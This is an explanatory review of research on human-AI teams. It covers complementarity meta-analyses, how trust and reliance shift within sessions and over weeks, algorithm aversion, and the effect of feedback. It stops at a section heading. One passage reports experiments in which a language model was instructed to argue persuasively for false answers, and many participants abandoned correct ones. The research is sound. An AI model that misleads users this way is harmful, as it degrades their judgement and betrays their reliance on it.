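# Short single-session studies and long-term adaptation in human-AI teams

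## What is human-AI complementarity, and how long are the experiments that measure it?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same task, most often with the AI advising and the person deciding. For example, a doctor may read a scan with a classifier's output on the screen, or a programmer may work from suggested code. Since 2020, researchers have run several hundred experiments to test whether such teams do better than the person or the AI alone. Most of these experiments last one short session, and the participants have usually never used the system before. People who use AI at work do so for months or years, and in that time they may come to rely on it more or less, or get better or worse at the job themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system based on a one-hour trial therefore needs to know how much of the trial result will still hold a year later.

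In an early example, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them $4 each. Participants read short descriptions of real people. Half guessed whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, and the other half guessed whether someone in US census data had a high or low income. Within each half, a third of the participants worked without AI, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short rule explaining it. After every guess, participants were told whether they were right. Each participant did 10 practice trials and 50 test trials, and the median participant finished all 60 in 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds per case.

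The AI's predictions raised participants' accuracy on the census task but made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on either task. The AI was right about 84 percent of the time on the census cases and 69 percent on the reoffending cases, so a participant who copied every prediction would have matched its accuracy. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, 14 did better than their AI. Alufaisan and colleagues report averages over the 50 test trials, so their results don't show whether people used the AI differently by the fiftieth case than at the first. No participant returned for a second day.

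### Complementarity, augmentation and reliance

Augmentation means that the team performs better than the person alone, whether or not it beats the AI alone. Complementarity is a harder standard: the team has to perform better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Some papers call this synergy. The complementarity gap puts a number on it:

complementarity gap = team score − the better of (person alone, AI alone)

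Complementarity is a positive gap. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) cite as an example experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who changed only the task and kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus person | Complementarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
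| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

The hotel-review team has the larger augmentation but the negative gap. A researcher who never measured the AI alone would have ranked that team as more successful, even though the AI would have done better with nobody overruling it. Augmentation is still the right measure when using the AI alone isn't an option, as in the work Vaccaro and colleagues mention where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. For other work, they argue, most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams mean complementarity, since otherwise one would just use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

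A team's score depends on what the person does with the AI's output, which can differ a good deal from how the person feels about it. Trust is an attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the AI's output, following it or delegating to the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes how the two can differ. Someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or may trust it highly only because it tends to agree with them. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. The hotel-review participants had only two possible answers for each review, so their four-point shortfall means that, per hundred reviews, they rejected four more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

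Asking people about their own reliance doesn't get very far either. Of the 200 participants who saw predictions in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, 80 described a strategy of reading the data and didn't mention the AI at all, and only 16 said they mainly followed it. Yet those who mentioned the AI and those who didn't were about equally accurate, and in both tasks people scored higher when their AI happened to be more accurate. (Part of that link may just mean that cases which are easy for the AI are easy for people too.)

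Even behaviour can be hard to interpret. When the prediction is on the screen from the start, as it was here, a person who gives a matching answer may have followed the AI or may have given the same answer without it. The usual fix is to ask for an unaided answer first, then show the advice and allow a revision. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed do this, but their review selected studies designed to measure appropriate reliance, and the practice is less common in the wider literature.

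### What the pooled experiments found

The main estimate of the complementarity gap comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. Those papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

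The experiments used different measures (accuracy, error, ratings of quality), so pooling them required a common unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around their average), with a small correction because small samples exaggerate differences. A g of 1 would mean the team scored one standard deviation above its comparison. On average, the teams scored g = −0.23 against the better of person and AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, and g = 0.64 against the person alone. Accuracy among the participants of Alufaisan and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With that spread, the average team would score roughly 2.5 points below the better of the two and 7 points above the person alone.

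The negative average holds up fairly well. In their preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone left out one effect size, one experiment or one paper at a time, and the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They found no sign of publication bias in this average, but they did find signs of it for augmentation, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high. The average can't predict the result of any particular experiment, because nearly 98 percent of the variation in the complementarity results came from real differences between comparisons rather than from sampling error.

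Some of that variation depends on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Teams tended to beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, but the pooled data can't test this explanation. The pattern matters for long-term use because a person's own ability can rise or fall over months of working with AI, which could change whether the person or the AI is better.

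The average effect also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Decision tasks, where participants pick from a fixed set of options, made up about 85 percent of the effect sizes and averaged −0.27. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, averaged 0.19, but this average came from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval included zero. Explanations of the AI's output and displays of its confidence, two features designers have worked hard on, had no significant effect on average.

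Most of the systems in that pool were classifiers and predictors from before the spread of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and code experiments involving generative AI. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Augmentation was again positive (g = 0.53) and the complementarity gap again negative (g = −0.35). Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task did better on both measures, though this comparison is between studies and other differences could explain it.

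The newer gap is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9 percent, because the rest came without a score for the AI alone. Most of the recent experiments therefore cannot show whether the team was complementary. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their estimates do not establish what happens to longer-term outcomes such as learning and skill retention.

### How brief the evidence is

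The average result of the 2024 meta-analysis describes short-term use, because the experiments it pools were mostly short. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) coded how much chance each of the meta-analysis's 74 studies gave participants to learn. The typical study had a single session with no practice trials, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. The median number of task trials was 30.

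According to the supplement, 332 of the 370 effect sizes (90 percent) came from single-session studies and 38 from studies that invited people to more than one session. All 370 came from laboratory or online settings, and none from a workplace. Practice trials were available for 155. The middle half of the trial counts ran from 15 to 100. At the pace of Alufaisan's participants, 30 trials would take nine minutes, although reading a scan or answering a law-school question takes longer than guessing an income. The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues had a practice round and 50 test trials with feedback after each, so it gave participants more opportunity to learn than most of the literature. Berger and colleagues also found that in almost two thirds of the cases, participants saw the AI's output while making up their minds, which makes it hard to tell whether they followed the AI or simply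 agreed with it.

Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and only three of those ten examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The rest reported one average for the whole session, which gives people's first uncertain answers the same weight as their later, practised ones. Berger and colleagues argue that this probably makes teams look worse than they would be after some learning. The argument is reasonable for people who improve, but an average would also hide a decline, for instance in someone who checks the first ten recommendations and accepts the next forty without checking.

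Feedback was associated with better results, but the evidence is tentative. Studies without feedback averaged g = −0.17 on the complementarity gap (95% interval −0.37 to 0.00), and studies with it averaged 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). Neither average is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the difference between them, −0.01 to 0.69, also just includes zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its output, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. However, the 0.30 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48 and rests on 24 effect sizes, which come from four studies according to the supplement's list. One of the four is the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which 4 out of 100 participants beat their AI. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is correlational. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and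 studies with feedback may differ from the rest in their tasks, their participants or how good the AI was. Adding the moderators from the original meta-analysis one at a time did not reverse the direction of the effect. The result is a good reason to test feedback in a randomized experiment, though it is a weak basis for predicting the outcome.

Other reviews, with other selection rules, found much the same shortage of time:

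- Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, went through 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. In 51 (19 percent) the researchers dealt in some way with the fact that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.
- Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found 11 that observed more than one episode of interaction.
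- For trust, *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) covers the 128 most cited articles. In 88 of them the researchers measured trust once.

The selection behind the count of 11 in 50 ought to have favoured long studies, because Moghaddam and Alipour were looking for work on how people and AI adapt to each other, and one of their three research questions was about repeated interaction. They chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, not to be exhaustive, so 22 percent isn't an estimate for the field. But if a search for adaptation mostly finds studies of single episodes, a search of the general literature is unlikely to find a larger share of long studies.

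The same shortage affects research on remedies. Designers have tried many ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, but *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for measuring accuracy and reliance immediately after exposure. A prompt may make people reflect on the first day, but they may click past it by the second week, and a single-session study can't detect that change.

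### Why most studies stop after one session

Money is the most obvious reason these experiments are short. Alufaisan and colleagues paid their 300 participants a total of $1,200. Bringing the same people back every working day for a month would have cost about twenty times as much, before any bonus for staying to the end. Professionals cost more. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting evaluations of human-AI systems, uses the example of a writing tool tested with 12 professional journalists, who were each paid $30 for a session of up to an hour. Its examples of "long-term" evaluations range from a three-day study to a six-month deployment, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether participants had time to form habits.

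Crowdwork platforms also encourage short experiments, since they supply large numbers of people for a few minutes each. They affect who takes part as well. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, people without particular experience of the task's domain or of AI. In the newer meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. A radiologist with a reputation to protect and ten years of experience reading scans may well start with a different level of reliance on AI, and her reliance may change differently over time.

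Controlled studies that run for several weeks ask participants to return at scheduled intervals. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists the consequences: some participants drop out, the sample leans towards people who are willing to take part, and participants may behave differently because they know their conversations are being logged. If those who find the AI useless drop out first, average reliance among the remaining participants will rise even though no individual's reliance has changed.

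Software is another obstacle to long studies, because a system in daily use needs bug fixes, updates and support that a prototype tested for an hour in a laboratory does not. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, list these needs as obstacles, along with recruitment, retention and the choice of what to measure and how often. Updates make complementarity especially hard to estimate. If a supplier improves the model halfway through a six-month study, the score of the AI alone rises, and any change in reliance could come from either longer experience or the better model. Wang and Baiocchi avoid this problem by assuming that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial, and they say that many generative systems fall outside the scope of their framework. Researchers can freeze the model for the length of the study, but users may have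 moved to a newer version by the time the paper appears.

### What a steady state would be

A hospital or a software company would most like to know the steady state, which is the level at which reliance and performance settle after continued use, if they settle. To make this precise, Wang and Baiocchi define the immediate effect as the difference between someone receiving assistance for the first time and someone who has never had it. The habituation effect is the further difference, at the same point in time, between someone who has had assistance all along and someone receiving it for the first time. The two add up to the total effect of long use compared with none.

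Suppose first-time assistance raises accuracy by 6 points, and the habituation effect after three months is minus 4. The long-run benefit is then 2 points, but a one-session study would have measured about 6. If the habituation effect were plus 4, the long-run benefit would be 10 points, and the same study would have underestimated it. A team has reached a steady state once the habituation effect stops changing with further use. Both effects compare assisted people with unassisted ones, so they describe augmentation. To calculate a complementarity gap, a researcher also needs the AI's own score at the same date.

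How long people take to adapt to an AI is an empirical question, and elapsed time is a poor guide to the answer. *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research* (Kjærup, Skov and colleagues, 2021), a review of long studies in human-computer interaction, distinguishes duration from saturation, or roughly how long a study ran from whether anything was still changing when it stopped. Someone who consults an AI two hundred times a day may adapt within a week, while someone who needs it twice a month may still be getting used to it after a year. Early measurements also include novelty effects, which are changes that come from a tool being new and fade with use, so results that level off after an hour may change again later.

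Some teams may never reach a steady state. Average reliance can stay flat while one group of users relies on the AI more each month and another is giving it up. Reliance can also stay constant while the person's unaided ability, one of the three numbers used to calculate the gap, keeps changing. If the supplier keeps changing the model, people have to keep relearning when it is right.

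## How do trust and reliance change within the first hour?

People trying an AI system for the first time are usually curious about it and often misjudge how good it is. Both their curiosity and their judgment can change within minutes, so a 20-minute experiment measures people who are still adjusting. How much they adjust depends on which errors they see, when they see them, and whether anyone tells them the right answers.

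### Curiosity about a new tool

Novelty effects arise because people put extra effort into a new tool, or consult it just to see what it does. Once their interest wears off, they use it less, even if it works as well as before. The effect should be easiest to see where people can choose whether to consult the AI. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021), Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues gave 201 crowdworkers that choice. On a mock housing website, participants had to find the one house out of twelve that met a list of requirements. They could check the houses themselves or press a button for a suggestion from the system.

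In the first search, 69 percent of participants pressed the button, and 57 percent did in the second, a few minutes later. (These figures pool eight groups that Tolmeijer and colleagues report separately.) Much of the drop probably came from bad advice. The system's suggestions were wrong throughout the first session for half of the participants, and use in that half fell from 66 to 50 percent. But use also fell, from 71 to 64 percent, among people whose system was always right. That smaller drop could be novelty wearing off, though it amounts to only seven people. When the same group came back two days later, 73 percent of them pressed the button. A single session can't show whether novelty caused the drop, because that requires comparing newcomers with people who have used the tool for some time.

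### Expecting too much

Many people start out trusting an automated system more than it deserves. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), university students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with the help of an automated aid. They expected the aid to be nearly perfect, and their trust fell sharply once they saw it make mistakes. The high expectation helps explain the size of the fall, because someone who expects an aid never to fail learns from its first error that they misjudged it. Alan Wagner, an aerospace engineer interviewed for Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, describes the same tendency to think of machines as infallible.

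People trust chatbots to a similar degree. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

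The first conversation shows how readily people rely on the adviser before it has a track record. In the first two experiments combined, participants who disagreed with the model on the first question adopted its answer 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent of the time when it was wrong, even though their average confidence in their own answers had been above 90 percent. So people could tell true advice from false to some extent, but when the model was wrong, more than half still gave up a correct answer because it argued against them.

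In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person instead of the language model. On the first disagreement, 83 percent of those who talked to the model switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent of those who talked to a person. The instructions called both an advisor, but nearly everyone who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. The model's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones, so participants may have been responding to fuller arguments as much as to the belief that they were talking to an AI.

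### Expecting too little

Other people reject advice that would help them. The best-known form is algorithm aversion, the name Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. They argue that people do this because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop following a satnav after it picks a slow route, but keep trusting their own judgment after picking the same route themselves.

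In the first of five studies on whether people choose their own forecasts or a statistical model's, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done, using data from their applications. The task took about 20 minutes. Three of the four groups began with 15 practice applicants and got feedback after each one on their own forecasts, the model's, or both. The fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants, at a dollar for each close forecast. Across the five studies, which had more than 2,300 participants, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

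People who had never seen the model's results were more willing to use it, so algorithm aversion in this sense isn't distrust from the outset. It looks more like the pattern Dzindolet and colleagues found, in which trust starts high and falls after errors. Participants also had to use the model for all ten applicants or for none, so they couldn't follow it for eight and overrule it for two. Giving up on the model entirely is a more drastic step than most users of an AI adviser have to take.

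In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 students played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, students picked a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then stayed or switched. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they rejected its advice 49 percent of the time in the first 25 rounds and 51 percent in the last 25. Students less familiar with algorithms in everyday life rejected it more often, which suggests that part of the reluctance existed before the experiment. However, none of the students were completely new to the algorithm, because they had already played 50 rounds against it.

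Players' reluctance to follow the advice also had little effect on how often they won. Always following it would have raised their win rate from 31 percent to about 35 percent, or roughly two extra wins in a 50-round game. Players couldn't reliably notice a benefit that small while playing.

### When the errors come early

If people react strongly to errors, the same errors could have different effects depending on when they occur. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* by showing 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods to 111 people, about half of whom had studied or worked in entomology. Each photograph came with a species label, supposedly from an image classifier, and a highlighted region meant to explain it. Of the 40 labels, 19 were right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the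 wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs, and the session took about 20 minutes.

Among people with entomology training, the order in which they saw correct and incorrect labels made a large difference to their trust. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, as 21 of the 28 reported afterwards. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, and it mostly stayed low. Only 8 of the 27 reported an increase, even though the last 19 labels were all correct, and 11 said they hadn't trusted the system at all. One participant noticed that the system had improved a lot towards the end, but found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

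The order made no significant difference for novices. They trusted the classifier either way and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't tell wrong labels from right ones.

The experiment was extreme. The system was wrong more than half the time, so an expert who distrusted it throughout had judged it fairly well. Starting with 21 errors in a row is also far worse than what users of most real systems would see. Nourani and colleagues measured trust and agreement with the labels, but participants made no decisions of their own, so the results don't show how much the order of the errors would have changed reliance.

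Tolmeijer and colleagues used a milder version, in which the house-finding system was either right or wrong for a whole session. Each participant did three sessions within a week, and the eight groups covered every possible order of good and bad sessions. When only one session was good, average trust was higher if it came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). When two were good, the order made no significant difference.

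Averaging may partly explain the first result. Participants rated their trust after every session, and trust tended to change gradually, so a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one. This would produce the same difference even if first impressions had no special effect. The effect of a bad start also wasn't permanent, since trust rose after each good session in the group whose system was wrong in the first session and right in the next two. Recovery may be harder where people can't judge the AI's accuracy for themselves, a problem Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) raise in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*.

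Good early experiences matter as well as bad ones. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, students who received more winning advice in the first five rounds rejected less advice afterwards (a correlation of −0.29). Losing advice in those rounds had a weaker correlation with later rejection (0.14), which wasn't statistically significant. The association with errors became clear only over a longer period, reaching 0.30 for errors in the first 25 rounds. Gill and colleagues therefore found both aversion and its opposite, with no sign that errors always weigh more than successes.

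Their round-by-round data show a different bias. Students treated a draw much like a win when they had relied on their own judgement, but held it slightly against the algorithm when they had followed its advice. After following advice, they rejected the next recommendation 21 percent of the time if they had won, 28 percent if they had drawn and 33 percent if they had lost. After rejecting advice, they rejected the next recommendation about 55 percent of the time if they had won or drawn, and 39 percent if they had lost.

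Trust and reliance also depend on how often an AI is right, not only on when it is right. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr and colleagues, 2023) varied accuracy in a repeated legal task, and *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) took the question further. Participants estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, before moving to the next case. The AI had either high or low accuracy, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. Trust and reliance were higher with the more accurate AI, and people's experience in earlier cases was related to their reliance in later ones. One person's 20 decisions are therefore not 20 independent measurements of reliance, because each depends partly on those before it.

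### Do more trials correct the starting point?

People whose trust starts too high or too low may reach a sensible level if the session goes on for longer, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether they find out the right answers. In each experiment, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some conditions but not in others.

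| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

*Share of participants who adopted the language model's answer on the fifth question, after a conversation.*

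When people received feedback, they relied more on an adviser with a better record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, and in the second experiment an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as convincing as one that had been right four times. The third experiment is the most reliable comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback. The percentages for experiment 3 are lower because the fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly with about 95 percent confidence, whereas in the first two experiments it was one they were unsure of.

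People without feedback had some sense of when the advice was bad. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted false answers less often than true ones, and afterwards they said that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one. But none of this carried over to the fifth question. They could doubt a particular answer and still be as ready as before to believe the adviser in the next conversation.

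When people did get feedback, reliance had more room to fall than to rise. In the first experiment, it fell from 77 to 54 percent over the four conversations with the half-right adviser and from 56 to 35 percent with the one that was always wrong. With the always-right adviser, it rose from 80 to 95 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust and lose it, rather than building it up. But in one of their exploratory comparisons, from the fourth experiment, reliance on the language model rose from 74 percent at the first conversation to 90 percent after a perfect record, although the increase was only marginally significant with a different baseline.

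Four conversations are very few, and people might work out an adviser's quality for themselves over forty. Most people also don't use systems that are wrong every time and try to mislead them. Still, the second experiment showed no improvement that more trials could have extended. Most of the studies that Berger and colleagues coded never told participants the right answers, so doubling their length might have produced more data on the same starting expectations.

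Even feedback often leaves people's stated beliefs where they were. In the experiment behind *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, and learned whether it was right. They then stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The researchers compared these statements with a standard rule for learning from evidence, Bayesian updating:

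new belief = (S × starting belief + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

S is the number of past observations the starting belief counts as. If someone starts at 80 percent with S = 10, one failure should lower their belief to 73 percent, and one success should raise it to 82 percent. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match).

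That moderate average came from mixing many reports that didn't change with fewer that changed a good deal, rather than from everyone adjusting a little too slowly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that the stated belief didn't change at all after 67 percent of them. Among the trials where it did change, the slope was 0.95, close to what the rule prescribes. Selecting trials with a visible change will tend to raise the slope, so this isn't proof that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn.

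People may still be learning even when their reported belief stays the same. By the tenth trial, under the rule above, another success would raise an 80 percent belief by only one point, and someone who rounds to the nearest five would report no change. Biswas and colleagues say their data can't distinguish this rounding from real inertia. Rounding doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Some participants never changed their stated belief within any task, although the feedback contradicted their beliefs as much as it did other participants'. At the end of a task, their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for the rest.

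People revised their belief more often early in a task, on 36 or 37 percent of the first three trials and on roughly 29 to 33 percent of the later ones. They may have paid closer attention while the task was new, or they may have had less left to learn in the later trials.

### What an average over 30 trials hides

In a typical study of 30 trials, one group might accept 50 percent of the AI's recommendations in the first ten trials, 70 percent in the next ten and 90 percent in the last ten, while another group goes from 90 to 70 to 50. Both have a mean reliance of 70 percent, so they would look identical in a paper that reports only the mean, even though they end the session 40 points apart. The first group may be on its way to accepting everything without checking, and the second may be about to stop using the AI.

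Averaging across people can hide as much as averaging across trials. Counting all recommendations, including those that matched the player's own choice, the students in the rock-paper-scissors experiment rejected 34 percent in the first half of the game and 37 percent in the second, which looks stable. But when Gill and colleagues split the players at the median, one half had rejected 20 percent of the advice and the other 51 percent, and the gap widened during the game. The players who rejected less advice outscored their opponents, while those who rejected more fell behind. The average player scored 50.13 points, where 50 is a tie, so the advice looked almost useless overall.

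## Where does reliance go over days and weeks?

A person's reliance on an AI may settle after the first hour, keep drifting in the same direction, or reverse. To find out, researchers have to bring the same people back, and the few studies that do mostly last between three sessions and three weeks. They find no general direction. People quickly relied less on a bad algorithm's advice in the first days, then changed less and less. When the algorithm was good, people's own estimates moved towards its estimates. Over ten months, Americans became less willing to hand personal tasks to AI, although more of the respondents were using it.

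### Measuring how much advice people take

Studies of advice taking often use a set-up called the judge-adviser system. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an estimate from an adviser, and then gives a final answer. The adviser can be a person or an algorithm. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

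Suppose someone predicts that a share will close at $100 tomorrow, the adviser predicts $120, and the person settles on $105. They have moved $5 of the $20 towards the adviser, so the weight of the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. This measure captures partial use of advice, which the all-or-nothing choice in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues could not.

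People can give advice a high weight and end up less accurate. If the share in the example closes at $101, the person was $1 out before the advice and $4 out after it. The measure also becomes erratic when the person's first estimate is close to the adviser's. Someone who goes from $119 to $121 on advice of $120 has a weight of 2, despite moving only $2. When the two estimates are the same from the start, the formula divides by zero. This is a minor problem in a single session but a bigger one over many sessions if people come to agree with the adviser more often.

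### Bad advice over eighteen days

The most direct evidence on how advice taking changes from day to day comes from Chile. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres, 2022) followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days, in two studies with two forecasting tasks. It used ecological momentary assessment, which involves sending people short questions during their daily lives. Participants received accurate or inaccurate advice from a human or an algorithm.

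When the advice was inaccurate, participants tended to take less of it from the algorithm than from the human throughout the 18 days, even though the two performed equally badly. The penalty on the algorithm followed a logarithmic curve, with advice taking changing a lot at first and then less and less until it was fairly stable.

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of days brings the same amount of change, so reliance falls as much from day 1 to day 2 as from day 8 to day 16. If the participants had followed such a curve exactly, 48 percent of the change over the 18 days would have happened by day 4 and 76 percent by day 9. A study that stopped after the first day would probably have got the direction of the change right, but it would have overestimated how much advice people would still be taking two weeks later, because it would have measured them while their reliance was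 falling fastest.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to assume that the study ended in a steady state. A logarithmic curve slows down but never becomes flat, and this one would fall as much between day 18 and day 36 as it did between day 1 and day 2. The change from one day to the next would be too small to notice. Eighteen days is too short to tell whether the curve has levelled off or is still falling slowly.

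Chacón Hiriart and colleagues conclude that first impressions are crucial. The slowing curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because someone who learned from every error without bias would also change their mind less as the days went by, since a tenth bad forecast adds little to what they learned from the first nine. The comparison between the two advisers is harder to explain this way. High initial expectations could explain a steeper fall, but not why people end up taking less advice from the algorithm than from an equally bad human.

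Someone who makes one forecast a day for 18 days still makes fewer judgements than a participant in the typical 30-trial experiment. But a price forecaster can look up the actual price the next day, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback may matter more than the number of days.

Reliance didn't level off in the same way for everyone. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, Chacon, Reyes and Kausel (2025) compared engineers with other people over nine days in two studies outside the laboratory. The 427 participants predicted either currency exchange rates or maximum temperatures. Engineers used the inaccurate algorithm less and less over time, and this trend differed significantly by profession and by whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human.

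Engineers may be quicker to spot that an algorithm is bad, or they may hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. The first explanation fits the insect-classification experiment by Nourani and colleagues, where people trained in entomology lowered their trust as errors appeared and novices didn't. Either way, a hospital or an engineering firm can't assume that its staff's reliance will change over time as it does in a general sample. Relying less on a poor algorithm may well improve the forecasts, and it does harm only if people keep ignoring the algorithm after it improves.

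### When people's own estimates move towards the AI's

When an AI is better than its users, reliance can grow in a way that the weight of advice does not capture. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues report six studies of three sessions each, in which participants rated companies' creditworthiness with advice from a purpose-built AI that outperformed them. As participants gained experience, their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's advice.

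Lee and colleagues also found that people whose initial estimates were further from the AI's revised them by more, but by a smaller share of the distance. Together, the two findings make it hard to tell whether reliance has gone up. For example, a hypothetical participant's initial estimate might be 30 points away from the AI's in the first session and 10 points away in the third.

| | First session | Third session |
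|---|---|---|
| Initial distance from the AI | 30 points | 10 points |
| Revision after seeing the advice | 12 points | 6 points |
| Weight of advice | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Final distance from the AI | 18 points | 4 points |

*An invented example that follows the pattern Lee and colleagues describe.*

The revision has halved, but the weight of advice has risen by half, so one researcher could report that this person is relying on the AI less and another that they are relying on it more. The clearest change is that the person's final answers have moved much closer to the AI's.

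Participants' initial estimates might change for two reasons. They may have learned to rate companies better by seeing the AI's more accurate ratings, which would improve their unaided baseline. Or they may have learned to predict the AI's ratings, including its mistakes. The second would be bad for complementarity, because a person who makes the same errors as the AI can't correct them. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether people's own first answers had got worse in cases where the AI is wrong.

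The movement towards the AI may also be weaker outside the experiment. When Lee and colleagues gave people additional information, it generally reduced their alignment with the AI, unless the information was close to the AI's advice. A credit analyst in a bank usually has several other sources of information, and some will conflict with the model's advice.

### Getting used to a tool that is some use

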